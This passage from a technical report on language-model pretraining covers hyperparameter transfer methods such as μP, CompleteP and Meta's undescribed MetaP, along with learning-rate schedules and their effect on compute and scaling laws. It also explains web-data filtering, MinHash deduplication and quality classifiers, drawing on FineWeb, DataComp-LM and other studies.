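| Weights | Standard deviation, width 256 | Standard deviation, width 8,192 | Learning rate, width 256 | Learning rate, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
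| Embedding | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden layers | 0.0625 | 0.0110 | 0.004 | 0.000125 |
| Output layer | 0.0625 | 0.00195 | 0.004 | 0.000125 |

The standard deviation of the hidden weights falls by a factor of √32, and every other value that changes falls by a factor of 32. A developer who used one learning rate for all layers of the large model would have to compromise between 0.004, at which the hidden layers would change far too much at each step, and 0.000125, at which the embeddings would hardly learn. Since a hidden matrix has 1,024 times as many weights at the larger width, a trial on the small model takes roughly a thousandth of the compute for the same depth and number of tokens.

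### Tests on language models

The largest test in the original paper used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a model of 40 million parameters, then used them for the large one without further tuning. The search used 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. If loss falls with compute as Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the original settings would need about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same loss.

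However, the baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the μP model kept diverging until the researchers trained it with 32-bit arithmetic. These differences make the test weak evidence that μP itself makes a model learn faster, though it is still good evidence that settings can carry over to a model 168 times as large.

μP also says nothing about depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, proposed an extension called CompleteP, which multiplies the output of each residual block by 1/L, where L is the number of layers relative to the small model. The updates of L layers then add up to a change of constant size. A factor of 1/√L can achieve the same with a lower learning rate, but the team argues that very deep networks then make poor use of their layers, because each block responds almost linearly to changes in its own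 weights.

With CompleteP, the best learning rate and scale of the initial weights stayed the same from 2 layers to 128. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent fewer FLOPs than μP to reach the same loss with 32 layers, the most efficient shape, and 34.4 percent fewer with 179 layers. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.13 and 1.52. But the μP models used settings tuned at two layers, which did not suit the deeper models. A developer who retuned μP at full depth would gain less from switching.

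The gain may be much smaller, judging by *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which compares training with and without a depth rule. Without the rule, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. With it, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Both versions reached about the same loss at their best learning rates, so the benefit lay in knowing the rate in advance. That benefit can still be large. Without the rule, a learning rate of 0.020 raised the loss by only 0.023 at 8 layers but by 0.098 at 20 layers. The increase at 20 layers is more than 4 percent of the loss, equivalent to losing more than half the compute by the same 2020 exponent.

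Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that models learned faster when each part of the network was tuned separately. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, they optimised learning rates, starting scales and other settings for 13 types of component in a 50-million-parameter model. A model with the best single set of values for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. When they transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times, so a test on small models would overstate the gain for large ones. The team does not know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or large models benefit less.

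In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory obtained less encouraging results. They used models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters to fit a formula for a single learning rate for the whole network. They then trained mixture-of-experts models of 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the formula and once with settings transferred under an extended version of μP. The formula gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage of training on high-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the formula and 42.2 percent with μP. Unlike the Apple group, they found no significant improvement from tuning four parts of the network separately, though the Apple group tuned many more settings and more types of component.

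Zhou and colleagues think newer architectures have made μP less necessary. Their model normalised the vectors that attention compares, and under standard rules its internal signals did not blow up as the model got wider. When they removed this normalisation, the signals did blow up, as Yang and colleagues had described.

Other work suggests that most of μP's benefit comes from a small part of it. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard rules. In models of up to about a billion parameters, raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make settings transfer about as well under the standard rules as under μP. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found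 that μP's assumption about how updates line up with the inputs holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept the updates in proportion across widths. A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, could largely replace μP.

In the newest tests, settings transferred across width but not always across depth or training length. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings tuned under μP on a small image model worked on wider models but not on a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that with μP for mixture-of-experts models, the peak learning rate transferred across widths, but longer runs needed a lower peak.

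### Which benefits a compute-equivalent gain records

These methods may help a model learn faster, prevent a training run from breaking down, or reduce the compute needed for tuning. A compute-equivalent gain measures faster learning, provided that both recipes were tuned equally well. Apple's factor of 1.32 measures faster learning because the researchers also optimised the baseline's settings.

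A short comparison can miss the benefit of an initialisation that prevents instability later in training. *OLMoE* describes two training runs that differed only in the models' starting weights. Both used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, but one cut off values beyond 0.06 in either direction. The two runs looked alike until about 450 billion tokens, when the run without the cut-off began to diverge. A researcher who stopped at 100 billion tokens would have measured a gain of about 1, meaning no improvement. If a baseline never reaches the target loss, the gain has no finite value.

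The measure does not include savings in tuning compute, because C counts only the final run. Trying eight learning rates at full size would take eight times as much compute as the final run, whereas the whole search in the GPT-3 test took 7 percent as much. A developer with a reliable transfer method can use the saved compute for a larger model or more experiments. Gundlach and colleagues gave every architecture the same search over learning rates, which makes their comparison fair but excludes this benefit. In practice the saving can look like faster learning, because a developer without enough compute to tune a large model trains it with poor settings. Poor settings partly explain the results of the deep μP models in the CompleteP experiments.

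### MetaP, a named method without a description

Meta announced a new method of this kind, called MetaP, with its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that MetaP let the company reliably choose "critical model hyper-parameters such as per-layer learning rates and initialization scales", and that the chosen values "transfer well across different values of batch size, model width, depth, and training tokens". The announcement gave no equations, experiments or comparison with μP. Nine months later, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent technical note on the models, could only repeat what Meta had reported about MetaP.

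Anyone who wanted to reproduce MetaP would need the rule for each type of layer along each of those four dimensions, the values Meta found on its small models, and the size of those models. They would also need to know which optimizer Meta used, how it scaled weight decay, and whether it multiplied the residual blocks by a factor that depends on depth. Because Llama 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, Meta also had to choose how strongly to weight the experts' outputs at the start of training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that public models handle this differently and that researchers cannot rank the approaches in isolation. The phrase "transfer well" also leaves out how far Meta extrapolated and how much the remaining errors increased the loss. Researchers cannot settle these questions from Llama 4's downloadable weights.

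A method that does the same job looks much easier to find. The Apple group published rules for the same four dimensions eight months after Meta's announcement. The rules include multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size and dividing it by the square root of the increase in training tokens. Code for μP and CompleteP is public. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Step Law, which predicts the best learning rate and batch size from the number of parameters and tokens. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives rules for Muon, a newer optimizer. Kosson and colleagues suspect that several commercial developers use similar methods. They point to MetaP, to configuration files for xAI's Grok-2, and to the GPT-4 report, which cites the μP paper that OpenAI staff helped write.

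The published rules are less certain at the scale of the largest models. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on 500 billion tokens, while Meta's training mixture for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion. If the batch size stayed the same, Apple's rule would lower the learning rate by a factor of 7.7 between those two amounts, and Zhou and colleagues' formula would lower it by a factor of 4.2. The two groups varied the learning rate differently during training, which may explain some of the disagreement. A developer who relied on published work would have to choose between values that differ by a factor of almost 2, or pay for large test runs to find out which is better. A company that has already done those runs knows which to use, and that knowledge may be the most valuable part of what Meta left out.

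## Learning-rate schedules

Methods such as μP help a developer choose the peak learning rate for a large model. The developer must also choose a learning-rate schedule, which sets how the rate rises to that peak, when it starts to fall and how far it falls. The schedule adds no computation to each step, but a poor one can waste more than half of a run's compute.

### Warmup, peak and decay

Each training step uses one batch of text, so its gradient is only a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole corpus. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly away from their random starting values, but it also magnifies the noise. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain the trade-off with a result from optimisation theory. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a constant rate η,

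excess loss ≤ (1 − ηc)^t · d² + ησ²

where t is the number of steps, d the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, c the curvature of the bowl and σ² the variance of the noise. Suppose ηc is 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the first term has almost vanished. At a tenth of that rate the noise term is ten times smaller, but 37 percent of the first term is still left. A rate that starts high and ends low can reduce both.

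Researchers often picture the loss as a long valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls as they move along it, and at a low rate they settle onto the floor. A language model's loss is much more complicated than a simple bowl shape, but according to *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026), a formula related to the bowl-shaped case predicts the sharp drop in loss when developers lower the rate late in a run.

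Most schedules start with a warmup, which keeps the updates small while the weights are still random. Over W warmup steps the rate rises in a straight line:

η(t) = η_max · t/W

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that warmup usually takes 0.1 to 0.5 percent of all steps. The table below shows how the common schedules differ after warmup. In it, t is the current step, W is the number of warmup steps, T is the total number of steps, u = (t − W)/(T − W) is the fraction of the post-warmup run that is complete, and S is the step at which the learning rate starts to fall in a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. The percentages are learning rates relative to the peak, assuming that the cosine schedule ends at a tenth of the peak and the WSD schedule decays over the last fifth of the run.

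| Schedule | Rate after warmup | u = 0.5 | u = 0.75 | u = 0.9 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πu) | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Linear to zero | η_max(1 − u) | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| WSD | η_max until step S, then η_max(T − t)/(T − S) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama 1 and Llama 2 all decayed the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. If a developer gives different layers different rates, the schedule scales them all by the same factor.

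### The schedule of Llama 3 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the schedule for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The learning rate rose to 8 × 10^(−5) over 8,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to 8 × 10^(−7) over 1.2 million steps. The batch size started at 4 million tokens, then increased to 8 million after 252 million tokens and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. At the end, Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, raised the share of very high-quality text and averaged several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

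Meta's report is detailed, but it leaves the length of this last phase unclear. Meta gives it as 40 million tokens, which would be fewer than three batches. The figure may be a misprint for 40 billion, the length Meta used in separate tests of the same procedure.

The schedule also lets outsiders estimate the amount of training data. The steps and batch sizes alone give about 16.3 trillion tokens, close to the roughly 15.6 trillion implied by Meta's figure for training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. A developer that wants to keep its token count secret therefore has a reason to hide the schedule too, even if the schedule is ordinary.

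### How much compute a better schedule saves

Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They tried several peak learning rates for every schedule so that they could compare the schedules at their best. The next table gives the lowest validation loss for a model with 610 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the compute-optimal ratio. The last column is a rough conversion based on the relation between loss and compute in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper.

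| Schedule | Best loss | Compute needed to match linear-to-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.711 | 2.9 times |
| Inverse square root | 2.665 | 2.1 times |
| Linear to 10% of peak | 2.591 | 1.17 times |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | 2.590 | 1.16 times |
| Cosine to zero | 2.574 | 1.02 times |
| Linear to zero | 2.571 | 1 |

Cosine and linear schedules performed almost equally well when they ended at the same learning rate. The final rate mattered more than the shape of the curve, and schedules with little or no decay performed much worse.

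Decaying the learning rate to zero helped more in longer runs. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to 10 percent of its peak. This saved 60 percent of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that Meta could have saved most of the compute for Llama 2 7B, which saw 286 tokens per parameter, by decaying to zero, though they did not train a model that large.

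The 60 percent figure needs two qualifications. First, both models used the same peak rate, which the team had found with a small model, but schedules that stop at 10 percent need a lower peak in longer runs. For 111-million-parameter models trained on 200 tokens per parameter, decaying to zero lowered the loss by 2.8 percent at the shared rate but by only 1.6 percent when each schedule had its own best rate. Second, the comparison keeps model size fixed. A small model gains little from extra text so late in training, so it needs a lot of text to make up a small difference in loss. A developer who could also enlarge the model would need less than 2.5 times the compute to catch up.

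Bergsma and colleagues explain why learning-rate decay helps by treating the final weights as a weighted average of all the training updates. With AdamW, the usual optimizer, this average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.002 and the common λ of 0.1, that is 5,000 steps. Lowering the learning rate extends the average over more steps, so more of the noise cancels out.

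The AlgoPerf competition tested training algorithms, including their learning-rate schedules, on eight tasks such as speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports on 18 entries from ten teams, which the organisers timed on identical hardware until they reached a set performance on each task. Distributed Shampoo, which used a different optimizer, won among entries that could try five settings per task and was about 28 percent faster than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces learning-rate decay with a running average of the weights, came second and was on average only about 2 percent slower than the winner. It also won the contest for methods with no tuning for individual tasks, where it was about 8 percent faster than the baseline.

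The competition's translation results show how much such comparisons depend on tuning. With tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW took 33 percent of the time allowed for tuned entries, and the baseline took 86 percent. Untuned entries were allowed three times as long, but measured against the same tuned limit, Schedule-Free AdamW took 94 percent without tuning and the baseline took 84 percent. The competition measured time rather than FLOPs, and none of its eight tasks involved pretraining a large language model, so these speed-ups do not translate directly into compute-equivalent gains for a frontier model.

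### Runs without a fixed end

A WSD schedule appeals to developers in large part because they do not have to choose the length of the run in advance, as they do with cosine and linear schedules. Zhou and colleagues report that several major projects have adopted it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team copied the current weights whenever it wanted a finished model and lowered the rate to zero on the copy, while the main run continued at its constant rate. In a trial of 500,000 steps, the length of the decay affected the result much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at the usual minimum for a cosine.

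Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules are flexible, but they have performed worse than linear decay in direct comparisons. In Bergsma and colleagues' test at 80 tokens per parameter, linear decay to zero reached a loss 0.84 percent lower than the best WSD run. Defazio, a researcher at Meta, also found that linear decay consistently beat WSD when both were tuned for the same training length. The best constant rate depends on when training will stop, so a developer who extends a WSD run may find that its peak learning rate was too high.

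Averaging checkpoints can take the place of decay. *WSM* (2025) derives the equivalence, and three steps are enough to see it. Start from weights w and add updates a, b and c at a constant rate. The checkpoints are w + a, w + a + b and w + a + b + c, and their average is

w + a + (2/3)b + (1/3)c

The later updates count for less, as they would under a linearly falling learning rate. The match is approximate because the training program calculated b and c from weights that had moved at the full rate.

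Defazio's ScheduleFree+ develops this idea for language models. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a 120-million-parameter model trained with it reached a loss that a linear-decay run took 45 percent longer to reach. At 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, the largest model, with 2 billion parameters, did slightly worse with ScheduleFree+ than with linear decay. Simpler averaging does not always help. In AlgoPerf, both entries that averaged recent weights scored below the baseline.

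Developers can also reduce noise by enlarging the batch. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) describes a small test in which a 50-million-parameter model with a constant learning rate and a growing batch did about as well as models with cosine or WSD schedules. An outsider who learned that a company never lowered its learning rate would therefore still need to know its batch sizes and whether it averaged checkpoints.

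### Why small runs may show no difference

In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues compare inverse-square-root, linear and cosine schedules on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 differed by less than 5 percent between them. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiment, the inverse-square-root schedule would have needed about twice as much compute as the best schedule, by the rough conversion above.

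The length of the runs probably explains much of this. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller model was trained on only about 72 million tokens, while the 610-million-parameter model was trained on about 12 billion. Early in training, the weights are still far from their final values, and noise is not yet the main obstacle. Bergsma and colleagues found that at 2 tokens per parameter, decaying to zero was worse than decaying to 10 percent at every peak rate they tried. A developer who tested schedules only in very short runs could therefore choose the wrong one for longer runs.

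The way Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency may also hide some of the benefit. They compared variants at a threshold of 5.3 because every variant in their experiments could reach it. A better variant may pass that threshold before its learning rate has finished falling, and the comparison then misses any gain from the rest of the decay.

Poor tuning can also hide the benefit of decaying the learning rate to zero. At the lowest peak rate that Bergsma and colleagues tested, all four schedules that ended at zero or at 10 percent of the peak came within 0.4 percent of each other, and decaying to zero was no longer best. In some training set-ups, a higher rate is not usable. When the team first tried one popular small-scale codebase, raising the rate made training diverge, and decaying to zero did better only after they switched to more precise arithmetic.

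However, long runs do not guarantee a difference between schedules. At the video company Bilibili, Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens, or 10,000 per parameter. Cosine, linear and WSD schedules finished with essentially the same loss. But the schedules they show all ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, so the test compared shapes and not final rates. The three groups largely agree on shape.

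A laboratory could gain a good deal by replacing an old default schedule, especially for a small model trained on a lot of text. It has less to gain over the best public methods, whose final losses are mostly within about 1 percent of each other, except in very long runs. A private schedule could still be valuable at the frontier, where nobody has published comparable tests, but the public experiments give little reason to expect a large saving from the schedule alone.

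### Two cases in which schedules misled researchers

A developer with more compute has to divide it between a larger model and more training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla paper found an exponent of about 0.5, so both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. By then, OpenAI and others had used the earlier rule to size GPT-3 and several later models.

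Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs to find the cause. They first imitated the 2020 set-up and obtained an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the 2020 paper left out, reduced the exponent to 0.71.

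Shortening the warmup lowered the exponent relating the best model size to compute to 0.60. The original warmup lasted 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, so its whole run would fit into the first fifteenth of the warmup. Small models had to train on far more text than they should have needed just to finish the warmup. This made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size quickly.

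The Chinchilla team had blamed a different part of the schedule, the decay. The 2020 schedule spread its cosine decay over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs in Porian and colleagues' experiments used fewer than 10 billion, by which point the rate had fallen less than 1.5 percent. Giving every run a full decay lowered the loss substantially, including in the larger runs, but moved the exponent relating optimal model size to compute only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size then brought it to 0.50, even with a constant learning rate. A change to the schedule can therefore improve models with little effect on their optimal size.

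Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how parameters were counted. They simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale, leaving out embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got an exponent close to 0.73 without any error in the schedule. So it is uncertain how much of the difference came from the warmup. But when Porian and colleagues changed the warmup in real training runs, the exponent moved, which is good evidence that the warmup contributed.

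Unfinished learning-rate decay made new training methods look faster than they were. Suppose a standard method takes 24 hours to complete its training steps, and a new one completes the same number in 16 hours with an equally good result. The new method appears to be 1.5 times as fast. But the standard run's learning rate decays over 24 hours, and on a linear schedule it is still a third of its peak at hour 16. If the decay had ended at hour 16, the standard run might have done just as well by then.

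Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in several papers on efficient training. They retested six methods on the language models BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and set every schedule to finish when its budget ran out. Two methods skip or copy layers, two select the most useful examples, and two, Lion and Sophia, are optimizers. With 24 hours, none reliably beat the baseline on downstream tasks. With a 6-hour budget, T5 trained by copying layers scored 38.9 on a test of following instructions, compared with 34.2 for the baseline. With a 24-hour budget, it still scored 38.9, while the baseline reached 39.5.

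The tests used single GPUs and models that were small even in 2023, so some of these methods may still help in larger runs. But a company training at any scale will overestimate its progress if it compares a finished run with a checkpoint from the middle of an older one. Outsiders cannot check for this mistake if the company publishes only the gain.

### Why developers save their best data for the decay

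Many developers save their best text for late in training, often for the phase when the learning rate falls. For example, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose learning rate stayed at its peak through two phases of data, then fell to zero during the third phase, which made up about 15 percent of training. Developers save good text because it is scarce and because, at a steady learning rate, recent updates influence the final weights more than older ones. But late in the decay, the rate is so low that new text hardly changes the weights.

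Li and colleagues trained models with cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without more curated text in the last 10 percent of the run. WSD with curated text gave the best average benchmark score, but the same text slightly lowered the score under the cosine schedule. They suspect that the learning rate under cosine was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) studies this more thoroughly, with over 250 runs. In the main experiment, a 630-million-parameter model trained first on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed number of which were mathematical. If the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model did better on mathematics when the mathematical text came early and was mixed with web text. If the rate stayed constant, it did better when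 all the mathematical text came at the end.

The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematical text was introduced and lowering it only near the end. Across 19 sets of runs, the best decay took up between 10 and 40 percent of the period with mathematical text. The two models tested were fairly small, but the results show that changing the schedule can reverse which data ordering performs better, which is a problem for anyone who tests data separately from the schedule.

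The very end of training may not be the best place for high-quality text. Bergsma and colleagues found that models trained with the learning rate decaying to zero had their lowest loss on text from shortly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports a direct test, in which researchers inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each run. The best position depended on the schedule, and could be well before the end when the learning rate dropped in sudden steps.

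Data introduced late in training can have a large effect on benchmark scores. Li and colleagues took one checkpoint from a model with 1.9 billion parameters and trained it further in two runs with the same learning-rate decay. Replacing 7 percent of the text in one run with examples of instructions and answers raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.8 to 51.2, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 12.8 to 28.9. The score on one test of common-sense reasoning fell.

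The effect may shrink in larger models. In an experiment separate from its final training run, Meta added the training problems from GSM8K to the decay phase. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on that test by 24 percent but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta also used the decay phase to judge new datasets. It took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with the new dataset making up 30 percent of the mixture. This takes much less compute than a full run for each dataset, so a company with a well-tested decay procedure can also choose its data more efficiently.

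### What outsiders cannot work out when both are hidden

Bilibili's two continuations had the same parameter count, number of training steps and learning rates. An outsider who knew all of this could not tell that the higher scores came from a small part of the text in the last phase. The instruction data resembles the tests more than ordinary web text does, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other work.

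Reconstructing a hidden recipe by experiment would take a lot of compute. Five candidate peak rates, five starting points for the decay and five for introducing the curated text give 125 combinations, even without varying the text itself. Using small models would make the search feasible, but short runs can make the wrong schedule look best, and testing data orders under that schedule can then make the wrong order look best.

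A published final loss would not be enough to judge a model's learning-rate schedule. When Ai2 tried different peak learning rates for OLMo 2, the training losses were equivalent after a linear decay to zero. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that when the final phase used high-quality text with an emphasis on mathematics, the model with the higher peak rate scored 2.8 points more on GSM8K.

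## Data sourcing, filtering and mixing

Developers discard most crawled web pages before training a language model. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan from 12 years of Common Crawl. Removing duplicates and poor pages reduced 184.9 billion documents to 6.4 billion, about 3.5 percent of the original number. Which pages a developer keeps can affect benchmark scores as much as a several-fold change in compute, and closed developers reveal little about how they choose.

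The best-documented public example is FineWeb, a corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain each step and the experiments behind it. To compare two versions of the data, they trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on each version and compared the average scores. They trained more than 70 models in all.

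### From raw pages to filtered text

FineWeb draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, which are available as HTML and as plain text. The plain text contains many menus and other standard page elements, so Penedo and colleagues extracted text from the HTML with trafilatura, an existing open-source program. Models trained on the result scored higher. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with models of 1.4 billion parameters. The average score across 22 tasks, where 0 represents guessing and 100 represents perfect answers, was 24.5 with trafilatura and 20.7 with Common Crawl's plain text.

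The next filters are simple and take little compute. FineWeb's software drops adult sites on a blocklist, keeps pages that a language classifier rates as at least 65 percent likely to be English, and applies length and repetition rules that Gopher's developers had used. These filters left about 36 trillion tokens.

After removing duplicates, the team tested more filtering rules, starting with those from C4, an older public corpus. The most effective single rule deletes every line that does not end in punctuation, but it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. C4's other rules together worked better and removed only 7 percent, so FineWeb uses those. The team then compared more than 50 statistics on a good and a bad sample of web text, tested 16 possible cut-offs and kept three. FineWeb drops a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters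 are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These three rules removed another 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent. The final corpus has 15 trillion tokens.

Fixed rules can also discard good text. For example, a common rule removes pages with too few letters, which are often garbled, but it also removes pages full of formulas. Meituan's team relaxed several such rules and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code. Its rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the usual ones would have kept 12.7 billion.

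Su, Kong and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA found that standard filtering rules removed 18 percent of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated highly (*Nemotron-CC*, 2024). Exempting those tokens from the rules raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.1 to 57.5, but its average on other tests fell from 60.9 to 60.6.

### Finding near-duplicates

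Many pages appear several times in a crawl because other sites copy them or the crawler revisits them. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so most pipelines find these duplicates with MinHash, which gives similar pages matching fingerprints.

The program first lists each page's overlapping five-word sequences, called 5-grams. The similarity s of two pages is the number of 5-grams they share, divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two pages combined. A hash function turns each 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number if the 5-gram that produces it occurs in both, which happens with probability s.

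A single match is weak evidence, so FineWeb uses 112 hash functions, divided into 14 bands of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. With r hash functions per band and b bands, a given band agrees with probability s^r, and no band agrees with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of a match is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For two pages that are 75 percent similar, each band matches with probability 0.75^8, or about 0.10. All 14 bands fail to match with probability 0.90^14, or about 0.23, so the program matches the pages about 77 percent of the time. The figure is 56 percent for pages that are 70 percent similar and 98.8 percent for pages that are 85 percent similar.

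RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 450 bands of 20. By the same formula, this matches pages with 75 percent similarity about as often, but pages with 70 percent similarity only 30 percent of the time. The sharper cut-off requires 80 times as many hash functions, which Penedo and colleagues decided was not worth the computation. Developers still use the settings they chose instead. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), for instance, reports using them for a Turkish language model.

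Removing more duplicates does not always improve a corpus. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than models trained with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages often stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, which may explain the result. The team got better models by removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.

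Small experiments can miss the effect of duplicates. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once. In a sample of 1 trillion, most documents had duplicates, and some had as many as 16 copies. A developer who tests on the smaller sample would see almost no benefit from removing duplicates that could harm a full-size run.

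MinHash also misses pages that share a template but differ in their details, such as salary calculators for different US states. Meituan's team looked for these by comparing embeddings, vectors that represent a page's meaning. This reduced the corpus from 8.0 billion documents to 6.4 billion. But even among pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, GPT-4o judged that 37.5 percent were not true duplicates. Requiring several matches before deleting a page lowered the error rate to 28 percent.

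### How a classifier learns what counts as quality

Rules can remove broken pages but cannot tell a clear explanation from a dull product description. For this, developers train a classifier on examples.

To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The prompt asked how useful each page would be for teaching at school level, to avoid favouring highly technical pages. The team trained a classifier on 410,000 of these ratings to predict the score from a page's embedding, which takes much less compute, and used the rest to test how well it agreed with Llama 3. They then scored all of FineWeb with the classifier in 6,000 GPU hours and kept pages with at least 3 points, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Finding out whether Llama 3's ratings were useful required training new models on the selected pages.

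Li, Fang and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on words and short phrases. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages, and kept the 10 percent of web pages that most resembled the positive examples. They repeated this with different positive examples, keeping everything else the same, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each selection. The results below use the same 22-task average as before. Random guessing on MMLU scores about 25 percent.

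| Positive examples | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, pages linked on Reddit, and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The mixture in the second row imitates the positive examples OpenAI used for GPT-3. Replacing it with instructions and explanations improved the average by 3.5 points without changing the classifier's design. A classifier measures "quality" as similarity to its positive examples, and the most useful examples may not be the texts an editor would choose. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited value for selecting training data.

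Different quality classifiers choose different pages. Su and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers to the same snapshot. Only 10 percent of the pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality passed both. A developer that says only that it used "quality classifiers" therefore leaves out most of what another company would need to reproduce its corpus.

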